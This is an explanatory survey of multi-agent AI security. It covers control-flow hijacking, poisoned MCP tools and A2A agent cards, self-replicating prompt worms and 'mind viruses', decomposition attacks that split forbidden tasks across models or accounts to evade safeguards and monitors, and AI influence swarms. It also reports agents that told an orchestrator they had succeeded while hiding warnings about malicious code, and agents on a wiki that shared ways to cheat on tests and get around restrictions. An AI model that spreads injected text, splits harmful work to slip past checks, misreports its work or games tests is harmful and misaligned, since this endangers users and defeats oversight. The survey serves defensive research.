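# Multi-agent security: how interacting AI agents create new ways to attack

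## What is multi-agent security, and where can interacting agents be attacked?

Multi-agent security is the study of attacks that arise or grow worse because AI agents exchange messages, share memory and delegate work to one another. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and usually some memory. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Developers build such systems to divide long tasks among specialized agents. For example, one agent browses the web, another reads files, another writes and runs code, and a coordinating agent, called the orchestrator, decides which of them acts next. Each connection in the system adds to its attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can influence the system.

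### Control-flow hijacking

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack called control-flow hijacking. A user asks a multi-agent system to look at a web page, and the orchestrator assigns the task to its web agent. The page contains what looks like an error message, with instructions to fetch and open a file. The web agent reports this to the orchestrator as it would any error. Because the report comes from one of its own agents and the orchestrator's job is to work around obstacles, it has the code-running agent run the file, which contains the attacker's program.

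The trick works because agents pass along both content and operational reports about it, such as error messages and progress notes. Orchestrators use the reports to choose the next step, so whoever controls a report can steer the system. Norm Hardy described this pattern in 1988 as the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf.

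Control-flow hijacking is closely related to jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, but the victim in control-flow hijacking. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent follows as if they came from its user. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (July 2025), treats hijacking as a variant of prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues class it as a separate threat because it targets the coordination among agents rather than any one agent's reasoning. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since the malicious text arrives by injection and targets the orchestrator's next decision.

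For their experiments they took three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT), with five orchestrators between them, and ran them on four models. The attacker's program was a reverse shell, which gives a distant attacker a command line on the victim's computer. The researchers wrote three versions of the fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and tried each combination ten times. Averaged over models, the malicious page got its code run in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. They also asked the same systems outright to run malicious code:

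| Model | Refused the direct request | Ran the code on direct request | Ran the code after hijacking (lowest to highest, by orchestrator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

In the GPT-4o row, the model never ran the code when a user asked for it, but systems built on the model ran it more often than not when the request came from a web page. The logs partly show how this happened. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. Agents that each behave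 acceptably alone can thus form an insecure system, a property researchers call non-compositional security.

All four models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to models of late 2026. The attack's success also depended on the setup. In AutoGen, it fell to around 20% when a single page carried both the fake error and the program, and attacks on MetaGPT through a malicious local file succeeded only 3% of the time. Three ready-made prompt injection templates from earlier work succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Triedman and colleagues take this as evidence that they had found a new attack surface, but three templates are weak evidence for that conclusion.

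### Where an attacker can enter

Web pages are only one way to attack a system of agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works, groups the points of attack by what passes between agents. Messages are the simplest case. A receiving agent needs to know who sent a message, where its content came from and what it was for. Summaries and paraphrases remove that information, which is how text from a stranger's web page came to look like another agent's error report. An attacker placed between two agents can also intercept and rewrite their messages without tampering with either model.

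Shared memory and files let an attacker plant instructions that agents act on later. In one of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, which rebuild the hijack with Google's Agent Development Kit, a web agent reads a page that plants a false "user preference" in its memory, telling it to send any code it finds to the code-running agent. When the user later asks about a different page that contains code, the web agent follows the planted preference and sends that code off to be run. Another demonstration exploits a loop in which the code-running agent can create web pages, the web agent reads them, and the web agent can then call the code-running agent again. A first intrusion can therefore prepare the material for a second. These working demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but they don't include success rates and so give little indication of how often an attacker would succeed. If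 the planted text also makes an agent copy it to others, the attack can spread with no further effort from the attacker.

Delegation can let an agent cause actions it has no permission to take itself. An agent that may only read web pages can still get code run if it persuades an agent that has the permission. Yang and colleagues trace a hijack of this kind step by step and find that every step can look valid on its own: the system is allowed to read the page, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the final order comes from an agent entitled to give it. Detecting the violation requires following the request's origin and authority along the whole chain.

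Two protocols now carry much of this traffic. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect an agent with its tools and data, and Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find and delegate tasks to one another across company boundaries. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by trust, since an MCP tool works under the control of the program that hosts the agent, while an A2A partner is an independent peer whose reasoning and tool use are hidden by design.

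#### Tool descriptions in MCP

An MCP tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. Whoever writes the description can put instructions in it, an attack known as tool poisoning. The attack can work without the malicious tool ever running. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes "tool shadowing", in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another, for example by altering the recipient of an email that a legitimate tool then sends. Tool shadowing worked in most of the settings tested on three coding assistants (Cursor, Windsurf and Cline).

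*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that MCP's own principles class tool descriptions as untrusted input but leave it to the host program to act on that. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a test of seven hosts against four kinds of poisoned description, with attack success rates from 0% on Claude Desktop to 100% on Cursor. These attacks don't require more than one agent, but having several makes them worse when the poisoned tool belongs to a minor agent whose output reaches a more powerful one. This happened in another Trail of Bits demonstration, where a tool with a reassuring name fed malicious instructions into the web agent's reports.

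#### Agent cards in A2A

Under A2A, an organisation advertises its agent by publishing an agent card, a short structured file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name, a description and a list of skills. To find a partner, an orchestrator fetches candidate cards, places their text in its model's context and chooses among them. A card can therefore influence the orchestrator before the advertised agent has done anything. Publishers may sign their cards cryptographically, but the protocol does not require it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, point out that a signature shows who published a card and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its claims are true or whether its description contains instructions aimed at the model reading it.

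They also searched the web for malicious cards. A probe of 36.1 million domains found 310 valid cards, of which two human reviewers judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card was closer to advertising than to theft. Its description said that the agent "should be the top recommendation" whenever the subject was crypto agents. There is little sign of serious abuse on the public web so far, but A2A still has little public use, the probe could not reach private registries, and the reviewers judged the text of the cards without testing how the agents behaved. Automatic screening was uneven. Nine AI models acting as judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 malicious cards that the researchers had generated as a test.

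Lotfi and colleagues turned the prose of the A2A specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched for attacks open to a participant who obeys every rule and switches on every optional safeguard. They found eleven. In one, an attacker adds tasks to another client's conversation, because the specification does not tie a conversation's identifier to an owner. Another exploits long chains of delegation. Each agent proves its identity only to the next one along, so an agent at the far end cannot check who made the original request, and a dishonest agent in the middle can collect the credentials that pass through it. About a quarter of the candidates their method produced failed expert review. The team analysed the rules and did not break into running products, but software that follows the specification faithfully will have the same flaws.

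### How the field took shape

The name "multi-agent security" is recent. Mehta's call for papers (2023) announced the first Multi-Agent Security Workshop for 16 December 2023, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans. NeurIPS's workshop page lists Christian Schroeder de Witt first among six organisers. Hammond (2023), of the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave a keynote there previewing a longer report, which appeared in February 2025.

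*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists seven risk factors, the last of which is multi-agent security. The report traces the security risks to two sources. The first is new attack methods that use many agents. Large numbers of agents can act together in a swarm attack, or agents with different abilities can combine in a heterogeneous attack. The second is the new attack surfaces that appear when many agents are connected. Control-flow hijacking falls under attack surfaces, since the attacker needs only a web page and no agents of their own.

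Schroeder de Witt and co-authors followed with a research agenda, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, in May 2025 and expanded it considerably in April 2026. They define the field as securing networks of AI agents against threats that emerge or grow through interaction, whether the agents interact directly or through a shared environment. The definition also covers interactions with people and institutions. Their taxonomy runs from collusion to attacks on physical robots, but its most practical part is a list of ways in which attacks differ. Four of these matter for almost everything that follows: whether an attack spreads beyond the agents it first reaches, where it becomes visible, whether anyone can trace it, and whether anyone can undo it.

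The hijacked system does badly on most of these criteria, although the basic version of the attack does not spread by itself. The attack is hard to spot because each agent's step looks ordinary. It is also hard to trace, because the code-running agent's log points to the orchestrator and not to the page the attack came from. The damage may be impossible to undo, since the user can't cancel a stolen medical record as they could a password.

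Security also differs from safety. Hammond and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm from a given system and security as preventing harm to it. A hijack is a security failure that becomes a safety failure when the hijacked system hurts its user, so one incident often involves both. The two still require different approaches. An engineer concerned with accidents may accept a fault that occurs in 2% of runs, but an adversary can try fifty times to trigger it, so security work concentrates on the worst case.

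### Worms, botnets and the charge that nothing is new

Computer security has dealt with similar threats before. Worms were spreading through networks decades ago, and botnets, large collections of hijacked computers, already attack in concert. Hammond and colleagues cite these as forerunners, but argue that human hacking teams can act only as fast as people can coordinate and botnets follow fixed strategies, whereas AI agents will increasingly be able to plan, adapt, collude and divide a task to slip past defences.

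That answer is reasonable as a forecast about attackers, but it doesn't fit control-flow hijacking, where the attacker supplies only a static page and the victim's own agents do the adapting. A traditional worm needs a specific bug in specific software and fails where the bug is missing. The hijacking page needs only a plausible story, and the victim's agents then work around obstacles on the attacker's behalf. In the AutoGen case, those obstacles included another agent's refusal. The sceptic is right that the confused deputy is an old idea, but the deputy now takes plain-language orders from anyone whose text reaches it and improvises ways to carry them out.

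Whether the number of agents matters is a separate question, and an easier one to test. Yang and colleagues propose removing the interaction and checking whether the attack still works. If it works just as well on a lone agent, the multi-agent system has merely inherited it, but if it weakens or fails, the interaction contributed to it. The test makes no sense for some attacks, such as collusion, because a lone agent has nobody to collude with. It does apply to control-flow hijacking, but the baselines that Triedman and colleagues report do not include a single agent that holds all the tools and sees the same malicious page. Their results show that these systems were easy to hijack, but not how much of that was due to having several agents.

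## How can one compromised agent infect many others?

An infectious jailbreak spreads by itself, unlike a basic control-flow hijack. The attacker jailbreaks one agent, and infected agents then pass the jailbreak on to others. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on a large scale.

### An image that spreads through conversation

Each agent in the experiment was a model that reads text and images, with a short memory of recent conversations and an album of recent images. In each round, the simulation randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner wrote a plan, a retrieval program picked the album image that best matched the plan, and the questioner sent that image along with a question about it. The answerer replied and stored the image in its own album, so images moved only from questioner to answerer.

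The attacker places one altered image in one agent's album. Gu and colleagues altered the image to match almost any plan, so the retrieval program kept choosing it. The image also had to make a questioner ask a chosen harmful question and an answerer give a chosen harmful answer. The researchers tuned it on 512 chat records from a clean system of 64 agents, changing either every pixel very slightly or only a thin border. Once an answerer has stored the image, it sends it to another agent the next time it asks a question.

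### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

The spread follows the same kind of equation as an infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. The infection rate β is the chance that a carrier infects a clean agent it questions. The recovery rate γ is the chance per round that newer images push the image out of a carrier's album.

With N agents there are N/2 chats per round. A chat can create a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer does not, which has probability c(1 − c). The image then takes hold with probability β, so the expected number of new carriers is (N/2) × βc(1 − c). Dividing by N gives the rise in the share of carriers, and recovery subtracts γc. Treating the rounds as continuous time gives:

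dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The 2 appears because only questioners infect, and only half the agents ask questions in any round.

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1 and their share grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. If β ≤ 2γ, that rate is zero or negative and the attack dies out. Otherwise, growth slows as fewer clean agents remain and stops when β(1 − c)/2 equals γ, at a carrier share of 1 − 2γ/β. The number of agents infected at the start affects how long the share takes to reach that level, but not the level itself.

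In the worst case (β = 1 and γ = 0), infection spreads from a single carrier to half of N agents in about 2 ln N rounds. That is about 28 rounds for a million agents and 41 for a billion, so infecting half of a population a thousand times larger takes only 14 more rounds. The continuous equation overestimates the speed a little, because the number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average. Calculating the same model round by round gives about 34 and 51 rounds.

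With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%. Raising γ to 0.4 puts the system on the threshold, and the attack slowly dies out. Starting from 75%, the share would take about 22 rounds to fall to 10% and nearly 250 to fall to 1%. Gu and colleagues propose β ≤ 2γ as a test that any defence must pass, but they leave open the question of how to build a defence that passes it.

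### What the simulations found

In a system of 256 agents with varied conversations, an image with an altered six-pixel border had made 17% of agents produce the harmful text at least once by round 8, 89% by round 16, and 99.5% by round 24. An attacker who jailbreaks one agent per round by hand would reach only an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds.

Cutting the album from ten images to two slowed the outbreak but did not stop it. The share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 fell from 78% to 54%, and the outbreak reached 90% around round 23 instead of round 18. With an album of six, the share in round 16 was 88%, higher than with two or ten, probably because the altered image had fewer harmless ones to compete with than in an album of ten. With some weaker alterations, the image still spread from album to album, but the agents carrying it stopped producing the exact harmful text.

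In the best-known result, almost all of one million agents were infected before round 32. The paper's title accurately attributes this to a single image, but the researchers started with copies of it in 1,024 agents to save computing time. By their model, an outbreak starting from one agent would need another 14 to 17 rounds to infect as many.

The setting also favoured the attacker. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, open models from 2023, and the researchers computed the image using the same models they attacked. Agents were paired at random, so any agent could reach any other, whereas many working systems route messages through an orchestrator. Neither a written prompt urging agents to produce and pass on harmful content nor an image with visible written instructions infected any agents.

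### How text came to spread

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) introduced Morris II, an attack that spreads between email assistants through a self-replicating prompt hidden in a message. When an assistant processes the message, the prompt makes the model repeat the prompt in its output, which the assistant sends to the next assistant using its normal email functions. The researchers used the attack to send spam and extract personal data. In the same year, Lee and Tiwari used the term "prompt infection" for the general pattern, in which a prompt injection makes an agent copy the injection into its own output, where other agents read it.

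Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentWorm* that such early attacks were short-lived because they stopped working once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned message. In the equation above, this means a high recovery rate. AgentWorm brings that rate close to zero by putting the attack in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session.

The worm targeted OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files that it can edit. The program loads these files into the model's context at every start without checking who wrote them. The worm gets an agent to add to its main instruction file a startup step that runs the attacker's command and a rule to pass the worm on whenever the agent speaks in a shared channel. In one logged run, an agent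 stored the worm 25 seconds after receiving it from another agent and passed it to a newcomer 90 seconds later.

These worms spread through text that agents read and obey, unlike malware that uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in computers.

The researchers tested three routes of infection: a link to a web page, an add-on "skill" from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message containing the worm's text. They combined these with three harmful commands and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the worm stored itself, ran after a restart and passed itself on.

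| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills worked best because following setup instructions is a normal part of installing one. Repeated attempts also helped. The infected agent could try each target up to three times, and on DeepSeek-V3.2, success rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after the third.

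No agent removed the worm on its own, and in all 90 infections it was still in the instruction file after five restarts. But its text degraded when agents had to retype it. In chains of up to five hops, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 hops as a skill and 4.1 as a web link, but only 3.0 as a direct message. Each model reworded the message slightly, until a coordinator's order read like a peer's suggestion.

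Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak across 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, between 95% and 97% of the population ends up infected, depending on the model. Even if they clean half, the share settles between 37% and 58%. The researchers assumed that every agent mixes freely and is as easy to infect as those in the laboratory. They expect slower spread in practice because real channels are noisy, settings vary and people may notice odd requests.

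AgentWorm's design can be adapted to agents other than OpenClaw. A version adapted for Hermes Agent, an independently written program, succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the corresponding route on OpenClaw. Hermes's scanner blocked the original commands every time, but reworded versions got past it.

### Crossing from one platform to another

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) addresses two obstacles to a worm's spread: worms are written for a single platform, and their text degrades as agents summarise it. The researchers wrote a program that reads an agent platform's source code and lists the files whose contents later reach the model. It found 31 such files in three open-source platforms. The researchers did not name the platforms while the developers worked on fixes. A second program repeatedly rewrote the worm's text, keeping versions whose meaning survived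 summary and paraphrase.

Many of these agents wake on a schedule, read a file of pending tasks and act on it. The worm writes itself into that file, so it runs the next time the agent wakes, with no human involved. From one message sent by an ordinary account, it spread in three-hop chains within each platform and across platforms that shared a messaging channel. It also spread from an agent with few permissions to one that could run code, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions.

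Zha and Wang's study is good evidence that a worm can cross platforms. They report 100% compliance on both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this is weak evidence of how often a worm would cross, because they give no number of trials and both models were already old when the study was done.

### Self-replication in OpenAI's training environments

OpenAI found newer models vulnerable too. On 25 September 2026 it published a post, "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", describing attacks found that June by GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-Red sends a prompt to a GPT model, observes the response and tries again. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, OpenAI also required the injections in these experiments to make the target model repeat them somewhere that others could read.

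In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email and book a training session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The reply therefore carries the same instructions to its recipient. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes more damaging cases. A fake system warning led one agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file, and another injection led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script.

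The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and an attack through the messaging service Slack worked on GPT-5.5. All of the attacks used simulated tool calls, and each example shows only one agent copying the injection. The examples show that recent models can perform the copying step, but they don't test whether the next agent would also comply, which is what β measures.

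### Mind viruses and a short warning

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured that next step for attacks that work by persuasion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. To make one, they had a model write many candidate texts, kept those that spread best and had the model vary them again.

The first setting was a team of six coding agents, one of which carried a virus and could only send messages. Viruses that promoted a harmless cause, such as whale welfare, spread more easily than those that promoted a harmful one, such as AI dominance over humans. The AI-dominance virus took hold in teams running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in teams running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The viruses spread much less when the infected agent could reach the team only through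 one intermediary.

In the second setting, agents met in a chain of brief conversations. After each conversation, the system wiped it and kept only the agents' files, and the newly infected agent then met the next one. Beliefs tended to mutate as they spread. One virus about American dominance turned into concern for the Linux computers the agents ran on. Viruses stayed stable over many meetings when they contained instructions to copy the text word for word and to perform some action, such as running an install script.

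As with AgentWorm, the virus's spread depended on where agents stored it. An agent that stored an action virus in the file loaded into its standing instructions infected its next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for an agent that stored it elsewhere. At 55%, an outbreak grows if each infected agent meets two or more others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer models were not always safer.

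The researchers then added a one-paragraph warning about "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" to the target's standing instructions. Infections almost disappeared, even when the researchers evolved new viruses to overcome the warning. In many runs, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the virus.

Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues tried three, the strongest of which told agents never to change their own files on instructions from messages, web pages or skills. The worm's success rate fell from 65% to 37% across four models. When a warning failed, the agent had typically read it in the same file as the worm's instructions and followed the worm's because they were more concrete.

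Several differences could explain the gap. The two studies used different models, and the mind-virus warning describes self-spreading text in general, while the AgentWorm warning concerns file changes. Infecting an agent through a skill also takes less persuasion because installing skills is routine, and this still worked half the time under the strongest warning. Neither team tested the other's warning, so the near-total immunity that Papadopoulos and colleagues found may not extend beyond persuasion between agents.

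### Evidence from live use

All the successful outbreaks described here took place in simulations or in test systems that researchers controlled. The most direct evidence about live use comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built a local copy of the site, where their evolved viruses failed because agents distrusted posts and because unrelated content diluted the message. Only a hybrid spread moderately well, by getting agents to run a script that directly overwrote their instruction files. CBINEWS reported that OpenAI had no sign of self-replicating injections in real incidents.

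Live systems may be poorly protected despite the lack of outbreaks. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that discards changes to the agent's instruction file, and no AgentWorm attack succeeded with it switched on. When agents were only restricted in which commands they could run, 70% still passed the worm on. But Zhang and colleagues examined 82 configuration files that users had published on GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. Most of the files were templates or backups, so they are only a rough guide to how running installations are configured.

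Attackers may have had little reason to use a worm. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in a typical coding team, compromising one agent gives an attacker access to the shared computer, and on an open social network an attacker can flood the site with posts directly. A worm becomes more useful when the agent with the valuable permissions is several hops inside a company and takes messages only from other agents.

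## What can many agents do together that one cannot?

An attacker who wants many agents can run their own instead of infecting other people's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes two ways such an attacker can gain from having many agents. A swarm attack uses their number, while a heterogeneous attack uses differences in their abilities, safeguards or access to information. If every agent were replaced with a copy of the same one, a swarm attack would still work, but a heterogeneous attack would fail because it needs something that only some of its agents have.

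### Swarm attacks

Swarm attacks are older than AI agents. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, thousands of hijacked computers send requests to one website until it can no longer serve its real visitors. No single machine has the bandwidth to do this. In "brigading" on social media, a group of people or bots votes down a post together so that fewer people see it. The site's rules permit each vote, and the harm comes from the total.

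Many services limit what each account can do, but an attacker can get around such limits by using many accounts. Suppose a service suspends any account that makes more than 20 borderline requests a day, and an attack needs 1,000. One account would take 50 days, but 100 accounts making ten requests each, half the limit, would finish in a day. If the service cuts the limit to five, the attacker could use 250 accounts making four requests each, which means opening another 150. But if 2% of the service's million honest users make more than five such requests a day, the new limit would suspend 20,000 of them.

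AI agents can notice what gets past a filter and tell one another, whereas a botnet repeats a fixed action that a filter can recognise and stop. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that split forbidden tasks into requests that ordinary users also make, and sent them from accounts that the service could not connect. The attacker succeeded 47% of the time with a fixed plan and 99% of the time when it learned from which requests the service blocked. It learned using a standard statistical method far simpler than an AI agent.

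Spreading an attack over accounts also hides it from AI monitors that read one session at a time. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave agents hacking exercises and compared ways of disguising the work. At a modest rate of false alarms, the monitor, a small 2025 model called GPT-4.1-mini, caught essentially every attack that split the task into steps within one session, but only 20% of those that spread the steps over separate accounts. A stronger model might catch more, but it would still read only one piece of the attack at a time.

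### Inference attacks

Attackers can split up information as well as work. In an inference attack, agents with narrow access each learn a harmless fact, and the facts together reveal a secret.

Suppose a company lets its agents see payroll totals for groups, but never one person's salary. One agent learns that the eight people on a team earn a total of $800,000. Another, working for a different department, learns that the seven engineers on that team earn $690,000. Together, the two agents can subtract one total from the other and find that the team's only non-engineer earns $110,000. Checking each agent's permissions would not prevent this, because both agents stay within them.

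Sun and colleagues prove that a service can't solve this problem using requests alone. They compare two cases in which the service receives the same requests, from the same accounts, in the same order. In one, the accounts belong to strangers, and in the other, one attacker collects all the answers outside the service. Since the service sees the same thing in both cases, any rule it follows leads to the same decisions. It can't stop the attacker without also refusing the strangers, unless it has other evidence of who is working together. The proof applies only to accounts the service can't connect, and real attackers may reveal a connection, for example by paying for several accounts with one card.

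Reading the agents' messages to each other may not reveal whether they are coordinating either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn in their research agenda that agents can hide their coordination in messages that look ordinary.

### Heterogeneous attacks

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the first clear measurement of a heterogeneous attack. They observed that many harmful tasks include a hard part that is harmless in itself. A capable model that refuses harmful requests will still do that part, and a weaker model with poorer safeguards can do the rest, which is harmful but easy.

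In the main experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote a sound program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then added it. The researchers used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused, while the weak models usually complied but often wrote code that did not work.

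| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

The best-known result is that Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 43% of the time, when neither managed more than about 3% alone. The improvement came from the second model, since a weak model that split the task but did both steps itself gained almost nothing or did worse (middle column). But Llama 2 70B was the most favourable case. Mistral 7B already succeeded a quarter of the time without help, and Mixtral's gain was small enough to be chance. The exact percentages are also less reliable than those from a review by security experts would be, because AI wrote the questions and judged the results.

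#### Tests on newer models

For tasks that people find hard to split, Jones and colleagues had the weak model think up related harmless tasks, send them to the capable model and use the answers as worked examples. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) strengthened this method, using GPT-4.1 as the capable model. The attack worked better when the weak model split the task into more pieces and when the researchers trained it to split harmless tasks better. They traced the gains to the capable model's answers.

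By 2026, researchers had put the weaker model in charge of the whole job. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it supervised copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. gpt-oss-120b described each task to the copies as ordinary engineering.

Capable models will help with a harmful task that has been split into harmless-looking parts because they judge each part on its own. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested seven agents on harmful tasks and found that all of them refused less often when the tasks were split this way. When the agents still failed, it was usually because they could not operate the services involved, not because a safeguard stopped them.

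*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the most careful recent test. It counted only hacking tasks that a strong model could solve but refused under the test's rules, and that a weak model failed on its own even with the same supporting software, so any success had to come from consulting the strong model. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, the weak model, Gemma-4-31B, solved 8 of 14 such tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software, it solved 3 of 9 with GPT-5.5 and 2 of 3 with Claude Opus 4.8.

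Other weak models gained much less. The smaller Gemma-4-12B solved only 2 of 21 CyBench tasks with GPT-5.5 and 4 of 15 with Opus, and Muse-Glimmer-30B solved none of its 35 BountyBench tasks. A weak model apparently has to be good enough to ask useful questions and use the answers. The strong models' refusals also depended on a policy instruction that the researchers had added, so the experiment tests the safeguards that companies actually use less directly. It does show that ability can pass from a strong model to a weak one in pieces.

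Russinovich and colleagues also scored answers to questions about biological weapons. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62 out of 100 alone, 75 with the supporting software, and 83 when it could also consult a strong model. Consultation therefore accounted for only 8 of the 21 points gained.

### An espionage campaign with many workers

Attackers were already splitting up work this way in 2025. That November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. According to Brown and colleagues, a separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work and gave them to different sessions. Anthropic later recognised the campaign by combining evidence from those sessions.

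This attack was closer to one operator directing many workers than to a self-organising swarm. A central program held the plan and handed out the tasks, and the workers did not need to know about one another. The workers were all sessions of the same agent, so the attack did not depend on combining different models, as the attacks in Jones and colleagues' experiments did. Using many sessions helped the attackers conceal the plan, because no session showed all of it, but it did not make the agents more capable. Defenders who shut down the central program would leave these workers with nothing to do, whereas agents that coordinated among themselves could carry on.

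### AI swarms and public opinion

Having many agents could matter even more when the goal is to persuade people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, work towards a shared goal while varying what they post, and adapt to how people respond. Such a swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

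Schroeder and colleagues' main concern is fake consensus. People form opinions partly from what others around them seem to think, but a crowd's judgment is informative only if its members judge independently. Fifty accounts run by one operator look like fifty independent opinions but are only as informative as one. Earlier networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted similar things at similar times, whereas AI agents can give each account its own style and schedule. The large volume of text these agents produce could also influence AI models that later train on it. As an example, they cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that web crawlers will collect them.

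Parts of this argument have stronger evidence than the whole. Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Neither finding measures how a coordinated swarm affects public opinion.

Sceptics can point to the large influence operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who cite this case, reply that people ran the campaign, which limited its speed and its ability to test messages, and that AI removes those limits. But if the campaign failed because it reached few people, producing more and better posts will not help unless the accounts also find a wider audience. Schroeder and colleagues expect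 agents to do so by mapping online communities and joining them, but that is a forecast. They also say the harms depend in large part on how platforms rank posts and on whether people become more sceptical of what they read.

### Agents that coordinated without an attacker

In 2026, a large group of agents coordinated without anyone planning it. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a wiki for programmers, into a message board. The agents were taking tests for OpenAI, and they shared ways to cheat on them and to get around the company's restrictions. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits by agents on the site, in activity that began in May.

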